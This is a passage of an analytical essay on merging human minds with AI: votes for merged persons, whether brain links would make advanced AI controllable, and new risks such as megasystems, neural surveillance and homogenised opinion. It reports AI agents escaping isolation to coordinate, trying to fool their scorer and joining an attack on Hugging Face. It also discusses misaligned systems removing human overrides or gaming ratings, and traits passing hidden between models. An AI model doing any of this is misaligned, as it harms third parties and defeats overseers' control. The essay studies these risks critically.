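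A merged person would need a dinner for each body, but voting is more like giving consent. People vote partly to express a judgement, and a completely merged mind has only one to express. In Parfit's example, a Labour voter and a Conservative voter, whose votes had cancelled out, fuse into one floating voter. That person could shift the margin between the parties by one vote with one ballot, or by two with two. If a million people merged and kept a ballot for each body, one mind would cast a million votes. One ballot per mind seems fairer, although the government would still have to provide hospitals for a million bodies.

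People who have merged only partly should keep separate votes as long as they can disagree. Many married couples always vote the same way, and nobody thinks they should lose a ballot. Even if members can lose their separate moral standing by degrees, as Danaher and Petersen hold, their votes should not be split into fractions, because officials would have no agreed way to measure the fractions and people would have good reasons to cheat.

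Zohny and Savulescu describe a harder case, a couple who are one person for most of the week and return to their original two psychologies for a few hours. The merged person wants antidepressants, but one or both of the originals don't. Zohny and Savulescu think doctors would have to weigh the autonomy of all three. Two people would come to vote if an election fell during those few hours, but only one would at any other time. Giving all three a vote would let couples gain an extra one by merging part-time. It might be fairest to give them two votes, since no more than two of the three ever exist at once, and to let them vote while they are separate and can disagree.

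## Whether merging would make advanced AI safer

Someone who doubts that Albert survives as part of Albob might still choose to merge if the alternative were worse. Musk and Altman think it could be. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* quotes a 2016 interview in which Musk said that widespread brain interfaces would solve the control problem, which is how to keep a very capable AI from acting against people. He said nobody would have to fear an "evil dictator AI" because "we are the AI collectively".

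Neither man has set out a full argument, but one can assemble it from what they and other supporters of merging have said:

1. A superintelligent AI system that is separate from people may act against them. Altman expects conflict between two species that both want to be dominant.
2. People who joined such a system would keep real influence over what it does. Musk's remark takes this for granted.
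3. The means of joining can be ready in time. Kurzweil's dates imply this, since he puts links between brains and the cloud well before the singularity.
4. AI with people in it would not lose out to AI without them. Goertzel expects a global brain to reach superintelligence before any single program does.
5. The goals of the joined system would be at least as good as ours. Heylighen expects the global brain to be benevolent, and Altman hopes for "one team" whose members all care about one another.

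These five people would not all accept one another's premises. Heylighen offers his forecast to counter "gloom-and-doom predictions", in which he includes fears of superintelligent robots. In his 2015 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel grants that the case for danger has some logic, but complains that Bostrom shows a disaster to be possible and then writes as if it were likely.

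That complaint does not refute the first premise, which is only that AI *may* act against people. The likelihood still matters to anyone deciding whether to merge, because a separate life is a lot to give up for protection against a remote danger.

### Keeping a say in what the system does

Musk's remark doesn't explain what people would do inside the system. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, describes several things they might supply:

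- Values: the AI system shows a person possible outcomes, the implant detects how much the person likes each one, and the system works towards the favourites.
- Thinking: people take over the work in which a misaligned system would be most dangerous, such as long-term planning, and leave the short-term steps to the AI.
- Decisions: the person can overrule the AI system at any moment.

A person who can overrule an AI system is an obstacle to any goal that the two don't share. As niplav points out, a misaligned system would therefore have a reason to remove that power or the person. An override protects people only if the system already accepts being overruled, and getting it to do so is a large part of alignment. Relying on the person to supply values has a similar weakness, because a system that seeks high ratings can get them by changing what the person likes.

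Long-term planning would give people much more influence, but the system would have to wait for them. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a second and Ruth, one of the imaginary radiologists, can express about 10 bits a second. Even if she needed no time to understand the decisions, she could answer at most ten yes-or-no questions a second, which would cover one decision in a hundred. The system would have to choose which decisions to show her, and that choice might matter more than her answers. Her approval could also become a formality, like that of British monarchs, who still approve every law Parliament passes but have not refused one since 1708.

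The human part of a merged mind can be in charge even if it is slower than the machine part, just as the owner of a company can dismiss its chief executive with one sentence because the law and the staff will back the owner. Human control depends on whether the machine part obeys when it disagrees, which a brain-computer interface does not ensure.

Musk instead pictures the AI as a third layer of the mind, alongside the cortex and the limbic system, which deals with things like hunger. The writer Tim Urban explained this view in a 2017 essay that niplav quotes. When the AI solved a problem, its owner would think "I got it", not "my AI got it". niplav replies that the comparison fails because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent planner with goals of its own. The feeling of ownership would also make the AI harder to supervise, because people couldn't tell when it had led them to an idea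 if all its ideas felt like their own.

Influence can also run from the machine to the person. In the essay where he says the merge has already begun, Altman admits that he has "a very hard time resisting" what algorithms prompt him to do. If using a phone is an early merger, the person isn't obviously in control of it.

A brain interface might make this worse, because software has to work out what the user means. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects AI to interpret people's intentions from limited and noisy signals. Whenever a signal is ambiguous, the software will act on its guess about what the person wants. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) warns that such interfaces could subvert people's autonomy, and proposes giving the AI in them fiduciary duties, like a trustee's duty to act in a beneficiary's interest. Courts could enforce these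 duties against a company, but someone would still have to solve the alignment problem to build a superintelligent system that fulfilled them.

### Two timetables

A merger can't protect anyone from a superintelligence that arrives first, and AI is advancing quickly. METR estimates that in March 2025 the best AI models could complete tasks that take a skilled human about an hour, with a 50% success rate. By May 2026, that task length had grown to at least 16 hours, which is at least four doublings in 14 months.

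Neuralink's trials have grown from one participant in January 2024 to more than 30. That is fast growth for a medical trial, but it measures how many people have the implant, not what it can do for them. The number of electrodes hasn't changed. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists a rate of 8 bits a second for moving a cursor with an implant, and Neuralink now reports one participant above 10. Either trend could change, since AI progress might slow or someone might invent a much better interface.

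Merge Labs' plan to detect neural activity with ultrasound depends on adding proteins to neurons. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* points out that this would presumably require gene therapy, and that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, a co-founder, said in the same article that the work would probably take "many years". The company's launch announcement, quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs*, says that realising the full vision means thinking "in decades rather than years".

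Governments and companies could also slow AI development. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group proposes to do this by slowing research, making AI laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

| Event | Date | Basis |
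|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | Kurzweil's forecast |
| Nanobots connect the neocortex to the cloud | 2030s | Kurzweil's forecast |
| Superintelligence, after a deliberate delay | 2040 | AI Futures Project's proposal |
| Singularity | 2045 | Kurzweil's forecast |
| Merge Labs achieves its full vision | Decades after 2026 | The company's announcement |
| An implant with a million electrodes | 2080s or 2090s | Growth at the historical rate |

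Even delaying advanced AI until 2040 would probably not leave enough time to develop a close link between brain and machine. If governments could enforce the delay, they would already have some control over AI, so people would have less need to merge with it.

Kurzweil's dates leave 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity. Goertzel expects a significantly shorter gap, and says that Bostrom does too. Goertzel also says that a machine takeover looks quite different if people are becoming the machines, slowly enough to feel that they are turning into a new kind of humanity. A shorter gap weakens this case for merging because it makes such a slow change less likely.

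The best reply is that people don't need surgery to join a network. The global brain that Heylighen describes would grow out of the web, which already connects billions of people. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* describes a possible merge through earbuds and headsets that read brain signals. It argues that augmentation is probably the only way for people to keep up with AI.

Devices like these could well be ready in time, but a phone gives its owner little control over the AI it connects to. The links that might let people take part in the AI's thinking will take the longest to build.

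### Bostrom's doubts about implants

In 2014, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons for doubting that brain-computer interfaces would lead to superintelligence:

- Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and electrodes can move. Healthy people can get most of the same benefits from a screen.
- The eyes already deliver data faster than the brain can make sense of it.
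- Brains have no common format for ideas. Each develops its own, so engineers can't simply copy a thought from one brain into another.
- To think much faster, a person would need an upgrade to nearly all the parts of the brain that make sense of information. Anyone who could build such an upgrade would have built a general AI, and wouldn't need to put it inside a skull.

*SRG 4*, a discussion guide to the book, asks whether any interface that arrives before human-level AI could be of much use to healthy people.

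Brain implants still carry medical risks. Within weeks of Noland Arbaugh's operation, many of the wires had pulled back from his brain tissue, and Neuralink had to change its software to restore his control of the cursor. So far, most people who accept such risks have paralysis or other serious conditions.

The objection about formats has weakened because machine learning can now find the patterns in one person's brain activity well enough to turn attempted speech into text. But this helps only with reading from the brain, not writing to it.

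The argument about upgrading the whole brain has become stronger. In 2014 a general AI without a brain was hypothetical. Engineers have now built very capable systems with no human tissue, and these improve much faster than implants.

The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the technology think tank IEET, complained that Bostrom's scenario depends on a sharp division between people and machines and leaves out cyborgs. Bostrom could answer that a cyborg's superintelligence would come mainly from its machine part, so engineers would do just as well to build that part alone.

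### What the human part would contribute

This is also the main difficulty for the fourth premise. While AI is worse than people at a task, it holds back a joint human-AI system. niplav argues that once AI becomes better at most of the work, the people hold the system back, and AI without people may outcompete it.

In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play.

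Speed causes a similar problem. Suppose that a person has to do a fraction h of a task, the AI makes the rest of the work a times faster, and an implant makes the person b times faster. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h/b + (1 − h)/a)

The table shows what happens if the person does a tenth of the work. The last column is for the case where AI could do that tenth equally well.

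| Speed of the AI | With a person | With a person whose implant doubles their speed | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 7.1 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 16.9 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 19.6 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 20 times | Unlimited |

niplav argues that an implant that makes people twice as good at supervising AI raises the limit on what they can supervise but doesn't remove it, because the advantage is lost once the AI becomes twice as capable.

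Hyperdimensional suggests that much human knowledge is tacit, like a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse, and that AI may need a close connection with people to use it. This could keep people useful for a while, although AI might also learn such things by watching many patients. Laws could also keep a place for people by requiring human approval for important decisions, but people could give that approval without an implant.

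Goertzel's answer is more radical. He expects people to become machines themselves, and a person who existed as software might run fast enough to keep up. But uploading a brain is even further away than a good implant, so defending the fourth premise this way makes the third harder to believe.

### Whose goals the system would have

Merging could remove the reason for conflict by making humans and AI one team, as Altman suggests. If an AI system ran partly in people's brains, it would damage itself by harming them. This would protect people only while the system needed their brains. Software that can copy itself to a data centre doesn't depend on its human host for long, and a copy that works better without the host would no longer benefit from keeping that person alive.

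Merging therefore doesn't replace aligning the machine part. Merging with an AI that already shares people's goals may be pleasant or useful but isn't necessary for safety, and merging with one that doesn't would connect people to a system working toward a different future.

The human part may not have a single set of goals either. Suppose Ruth, Idris and a nurse called Noor belong to a joint system that has money to spend on new scanners, research or shorter working hours:

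| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Scanners | Research | Shorter hours |
| Idris | Research | Shorter hours | Scanners |
| Noor | Shorter hours | Scanners | Research |

Two of the three prefer scanners to research, two prefer research to shorter hours, and two prefer shorter hours to scanners. Whichever option the system chooses, a majority would prefer another. If it holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, it can produce any of the three results by choosing which pair comes first. Condorcet, who also proved the jury theorem, discovered this paradox. A complete merger would end the disagreement only because the three would no longer be separate people.

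Heylighen expects conflict to decline as the network strengthens useful connections. That might help Ruth and her colleagues find a compromise none of them had thought of, but it wouldn't help when people want incompatible things.

A merged mind with human goals might still be dangerous. Pearce thinks that human nature in its present form is a bigger threat to the future than rogue AI, and notes that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. He expects people to live in symbiosis with AI, but he also wants them to rewrite their own biology to become less violent. If he is right about human nature, a merger that preserved people's goals would give a dangerous species much more power.

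Some critics doubt that a successful merger would save humanity. Altman wrote that people could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed, or figure out what a successful merge looks like. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that a successful merge would end our species too. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's forecast, in which human intelligence becomes mostly artificial, but an exaggeration if merging only means wearing earbuds.

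### Using brain links without merging

Brain interfaces might make AI safer in a more modest way, by supplying information about what people value. Companies already train AI on people's ratings of its answers. Recordings of the raters' brain activity could reveal reactions that they didn't report or couldn't put into words. Mineault and colleagues think this might be especially useful for moral judgements and for automatic skills, such as avoiding an accident while driving.

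Early attempts to improve AI models by training them on brain data have had mixed results. One team trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models became better at recognising speech and at tasks that depend on meaning. Another team trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suspect there was too little data, and recommend recording each person for tens or even hundreds of hours. In 2024 they knew of no clear demonstration that brain data had improved an AI system in a way directly relevant to safety.

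Other sources of data, such as speech, are also cheaper to collect than brain data. People speak at about 39 bits a second, or some 70,000 bits in half an hour. The fastest speech implant that Mineault and colleagues list, at about 13 bits a second, would provide 24,000 in the same time. Collecting data with an implant is therefore worthwhile only if it reveals something that people don't say.

A brain recording may not show what a person values. It might show that Ruth wants a cigarette, even though she wishes she didn't. niplav doubts that brains keep a person's ultimate values separate from their habits and plans in a form an AI system could use. AI might also learn dangerous things from people. The Transmitter gives the example of Sydney, a hostile chatbot that had learned from text on the internet, possibly including people's arguments on social media. Mineault and colleagues would copy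 only selected features of the mind, such as the ability to cooperate.

Another hope is that enhanced researchers could solve alignment sooner. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggests connecting researchers' brains so that they could share an idea and its context. Bostrom said in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that enhancing human cognition first was perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence.

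But the people who make AI more capable could use the same technology. Suppose that alignment needs ten more years and superintelligence needs eight. If implants double everyone's speed, superintelligence arrives in four years and alignment in five, so alignment still comes too late. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* notes that Bostrom thought smarter people could bring superintelligence closer.

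Implants would change the order only if they helped safety researchers more than others. niplav suggests this could happen if a company with a large lead gave its implants only to people working on safety, or if the implants made people wiser as well as cleverer. *Cause Area*, a proposal for funders, recommends developing risk-reducing neurotechnologies first. No company has promised to limit its customers to people working on safety, and Merge Labs wants as many people as possible to use its device.

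Better brain data could also help engineers build more powerful AI. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (McCay, 2026) describes the hypothesis that such data would lead to models that learn from fewer examples and use less energy. More companies and countries could then afford to build the most advanced systems, and governments would have many more of them to regulate.

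## New risks a merged mind would bring

Joining people to AI, or to one another, could create new dangers. Some would arise even if every AI system did exactly what its maker wanted.

### Systems that nobody designed

Schneider thinks it won't be enough for each company to test its own chatbot and retrain it if it behaves badly, because of what she and Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem. When services from rival companies are connected and adapt to one another, the combined system may do things that no company intended or has the authority to stop. She compares testing one chatbot to studying a single bird to explain a flock.

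Even very simple programs can cause problems when they interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set the price of a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

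That was a mistake, and a person who noticed it could fix it in a minute. Schneider also fears that a megasystem could develop goals. Her evidence includes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's programs learned, without being told to, to collect objects and use them against the other team. But OpenAI had trained both teams in the same game, with rewards for winning. The experiment shows that AI systems can surprise their makers, but not that services from rival companies would turn into one agent.

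Schneider's worry would come true only if the services had enough access to affect one another and nobody could disconnect them. The best reply is that governments already manage systems that nobody designed. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast.

An exchange can do this because it can identify its own trades. Schneider's network identification problem is that people connected to an AI network may not be able to tell where it begins and ends. Suppose Ruth, one of the imaginary radiologists, uses an app to compare scans. The app may send her data to a second company's language model and a third company's database, and each may use the data for other purposes. A government may be secretly drawing on all three. Schneider says even specialists might be unable to tell how many such networks Ruth belongs to.

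Not knowing where something came from is often harmless, as when people use electricity without knowing which power station produced it. It matters more when the network supplies beliefs, because people need to know where a claim came from to judge whether to trust it. Governments could make companies list the services behind each app, as food companies list ingredients, though the list would leave out any secret users.

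### Agents that organised themselves

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents coordinating without being instructed to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

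The incident shows that agents can form something like an organisation within days without being asked. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that before she helped investigate, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that OpenAI had set them up to work together. The incident involved no merged humans, so it isn't evidence about how a merged mind would behave.

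The case fits only part of Schneider's argument, because one company ran all the agents and gave them similar tasks. They therefore had a common purpose from the start, which rival services would not have. METR's account is also limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI has promised to restrict its agents' internet access, isolate them better and monitor their reasoning more closely, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. A company can do this in its own laboratory, but it would be much harder on the open internet, where people want their agents to deal with other agents. If some agents were also part of people's thinking, isolating them would mean cutting people off from part of their own minds.

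### Pressure to merge

People might also find a merger hard to refuse. If linked workers got more done, employers would prefer them, and someone who valued privacy might have to choose between a brain link and a job. Sotala and Valpola ask whether governments should restrict such mergers to prevent this pressure, but they doubt that a ban would work if the advantages were large and violations were hard to detect. They also raise the possibility of an arms race, since armies might want linked soldiers or spies.

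For minds that exist as software, they expect something more extreme:

1. Employers can copy such a mind, and will pay to copy the most productive ones.
2. Minds that don't care about preserving their own identity can do things that others refuse to do. They can merge, absorb strangers' memories, or let engineers experiment on copies and delete the failures.
3. This makes them more productive.
4. Employers therefore copy them more than others, until a large share of all minds are indifferent to their own identity.

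A tiny advantage could be enough for one mind to take over a profession. Suppose the best worker is a tenth of a percentage point more effective than the second best and is happy for employers to make copies. Every employer might then choose the best worker. If the profession has five million jobs, copies of that one mind would fill them all, leaving none for the second best. By comparison, in a simple model of biological evolution, a gene that gave people a 0.1% advantage would need about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 1% of a population to 99%.

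Employers could compare two workers more easily by having copies of each do many jobs in parallel. By ordinary means, they would struggle to find the better one. If each worker's output varied by about 10% from job to job, an employer would need to watch both do some 157,000 jobs to have a good chance of telling them apart.

A stronger objection is that copies share their mistakes. If every contract lawyer except the second-best were a copy of the same mind, the second-best might find a loophole that all the copies had missed. Employers who understood this would pay for a variety of minds.

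The third step is also doubtful, since closer connection helps with some tasks and hurts with others. The best lawyer might refuse to merge with anyone and still be glad to sell copies. A mind that refuses to be copied leaves no copies, however talented it is, so the argument gives good reason to expect selection for minds willing to be copied, but much less reason to expect selection for minds willing to merge.

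Sotala and Valpola also imagine minds that trade memories so freely that they differ only in their goals. Goals that spread easily would then outcompete others. A mind that wanted only to copy itself would have an advantage over one that insisted on protecting a particular landmark. Two minds with compatible goals, such as one devoted to Finland's economy and one devoted to Sweden's, might merge as a kind of treaty that neither could break.

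### Success with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, worried that competition could keep producing complex and intelligent systems while eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one of his scenarios, people hand over their thinking to outside programs that aren't conscious, first to do arithmetic, then to choose their words, and finally to manage their lives. Each step saves effort, but the result could be a thriving economy with no conscious beings left to enjoy anything.

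In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) repeats this scenario and compares competition among AI systems to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. In the 1960s, Spiegelman moved a virus's genetic material from one test tube to the next, each time giving it everything it needed to copy itself. Shorter strands copied faster, and after 74 transfers the strands had lost 83% of their length, including parts the virus would have needed to live outside the tube.

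Bostrom's scenario is possible only if consciousness, like those lost parts, takes effort and competitors can do without it. If any system that thinks flexibly enough is conscious, as some theories suggest, competition would not remove consciousness. Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or deny that evolution would lead to his scenario by default.

If it would, he thinks people could avoid disaster only by taking control of their own evolution. That would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton might stop harmful competition, but everyone would depend on whoever controlled it.

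### One member who steers the rest

A merged group could concentrate power in a similar way. Lyreskog and colleagues describe a network of a thousand people in which a handful receive all the data and the rest receive only some of it. Investigators can often trace a government's terrible acts to decisions by particular people. In a network like this, where an AI system combines everyone's contributions, they might find that no particular person made the decision.

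An owner wouldn't need to control many members. Suppose a network of 1,000 people decides by majority vote and the owner controls b of the votes. If the others vote independently and are evenly split on average, the owner wins with a probability of about

Φ(b / √(1,000 − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10 votes the owner wins 62% of the time, with 32 votes about 85%, and with 64 votes 98%. This works only when the others are divided. If 70% of them favour one side, 64 votes will almost never change the result.

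Members who see that something is wrong also need to be able to say so. In *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind* (*Philosophy Now*), Sirois doubts that a hivemind would tolerate dissent, since people on social media already attack those who break with the group. He adds that members don't really control their freedom if they keep it only as long as the collective wants them to.

In October 1962, a Soviet submarine near Cuba was out of contact with Moscow while American ships dropped depth charges around it. By most accounts, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree. If the officers had shared one mind, Arkhipov's doubts might still have prevailed, but they could also have lost to a stronger impulse, because he could not have refused as a separate person.

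A merged group could also fail all at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Machines that ran other software kept working. Engineers could protect a merged group by keeping some members disconnected or on a different system, but like other safeguards, this would make the group less merged.

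### Reading and changing thoughts

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argues that brain-computer interfaces could help totalitarian governments take power and keep it. Such a government could monitor its subjects' thoughts and stimulate their brains to punish or even remove dissenting ones. Rafferty (2021) emphasizes stimulation more than surveillance. Dictatorships often end when people close to the ruler lose faith or when a successor changes course. A ruler who could detect disloyalty before anyone acted on it might prevent both.

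Speech implants have made it more plausible that a merged mind could expose private thoughts. In 2025 Erin Kunz and her colleagues reported a system that decoded sentences people with paralysis silently imagined speaking, with up to 74% accuracy. It sometimes also picked up numbers when people were silently counting. The team tested a defence in which the implant ignored inner speech until the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. A government that controlled the software could switch off this protection.

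Nobody has removed a specific belief from a person's brain. Deep brain stimulation is sometimes followed by personality changes, but these are too crude to target one belief. A device could still punish someone without that precision, by causing pain or fear.

Secret services have tried to control minds before. The Harvard Gazette's *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat* (2025) reports on a scholar's paper that draws on history to urge caution about brain interfaces. In MKUltra, a well-known American programme that began in 1953, the CIA gave LSD to people without their knowledge. The programme shows that a democratic government was willing to attempt mind control, though it never produced a reliable method.

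The main obstacle to Rafferty's scenario is scale, because most people would need cheap interfaces that both read from and write to the brain in detail. A government that operated on 1,000 people a day would need about 27 years to give implants to a city of 10 million, and it could already learn a great deal from phones and cameras. But a ruler who mainly feared a coup could start with a few hundred generals and officials.

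### What the law protects

Some governments have begun to protect neural data, which is information measured from a person's nervous system. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator. At least four American states (Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut) have added neural data to their privacy laws. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

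These American laws mainly give consumers rights against companies. Colorado's covers brain data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. Privacy laws also deal mostly with what a device reads from the brain and much less with what it writes to the brain. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing writing. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces. But the act doesn't apply to national security, and a government that wanted to control dissent would probably claim national security as its reason.

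None of these laws was written for merged minds. If Ruth's impression of a scan becomes part of Idris's memory, she can't have it deleted without changing him. She may also know things her patients told her in confidence. Sotala and Valpola point out that someone with no secrets of their own might still refuse to merge, to protect what others have told them.

### Enemies inside the link

Sotala and Valpola also imagine an enemy who attacks a rival group by creating a flawed software mind and sending it to merge with the group. The mind might have hidden goals or false information, or it might disrupt the group's thinking. It could believe it was sincere, so questioning it wouldn't reveal the threat.

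Nobody can test on merged people whether a mind that accepts another's knowledge also takes on its goals, but language models offer a loose comparison. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This worked only when the two models had started from the same or a closely matched base model, so it may tell us little about human brains, but it does make it harder to assume that a mind could safely accept another's knowledge without its goals.

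Sotala and Valpola compare minds that trade memories to bacteria, which readily take up useful genes from one another. But bacteria also have enzymes that cut up foreign DNA. A merged group could likewise quarantine a new member's memories and test them before sharing them. These tests would best protect the group against errors that someone had thought to look for.

Implants can be attacked whether or not minds are merged. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and his colleagues used cheap headsets to record volunteers' brain responses to pictures of things such as bank cards and faces. From these responses they could guess private facts, such as where someone banked, somewhat better than chance. In 2017 American regulators said that about 465,000 pacemakers needed a software update because a nearby attacker might be able to change the heart's rhythm or drain the battery. The regulators knew of no patient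 who had been attacked. US law now requires makers of new connected medical devices to plan for fixing such flaws. This is the best defence available, but an implant may have to keep working after the company that supports it has closed.

The manipulation by chatbots that Schneider fears doesn't require an implant. She thinks chatbots could copy the methods of social media feeds, which favour quick, emotional learning over careful thought. She doesn't measure the effect, but a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues measured part of it. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The chatbots changed many people's minds, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants knew they were in an experiment and were paid to keep talking, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary life.

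### People growing more alike

AI could make people more alike even if nobody tries to manipulate them. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal and his colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces about subjects such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans.

Using several models may not add much variety. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and her colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

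AI writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. In experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and her colleagues published in 2026, more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and their own views moved towards that side. Most didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it made little difference. The researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so the experiments show how a popular assistant could affect opinion, but they don't show that assistants are now making everyone agree.

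The evidence is mixed. Joshua Ashkinaze and his colleagues showed people ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from AI, and asked them for new ones. When people saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative. The effect probably depends on whether AI gives everyone the same suggestion or shows them ideas they wouldn't otherwise have seen.

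If people do grow more alike, they will more often make the same mistakes as one another, and a society could lose much of the benefit of having many minds even if those minds stay separate.

### Which risks need a merger

Takshashila Institution's *Technological power in today’s world is much too concentrated* observes that social media has transformed society with only an indirect connection to the brain. Many of the other risks don't need a closer one either:

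| What has to exist first | Risks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who have merged into one conscious mind | Nobody separate is left to dissent or leave; a planted mind becomes part of everyone | Nobody has done this |
| Implants, but no merged consciousness | Governments read thoughts or punish them; attackers hack the device; employers press people to accept a link | Small medical trials, with reading far ahead of writing |
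| Ordinary networks | Separate AI services combine into a megasystem; users can't identify what influences them; owners steer group decisions; chatbots mislead people or make them more alike; one fault stops everything | Already in use |

Two risks don't fit neatly into the table. Selection for minds that don't care about their own identity could happen only among minds that exist as software, but it could begin before any of them merged. Bostrom's world without enjoyment could come about without implants or a merger, because people could hand over their thinking through a phone. A ban on brain links would therefore not reduce that risk or any in the bottom row.
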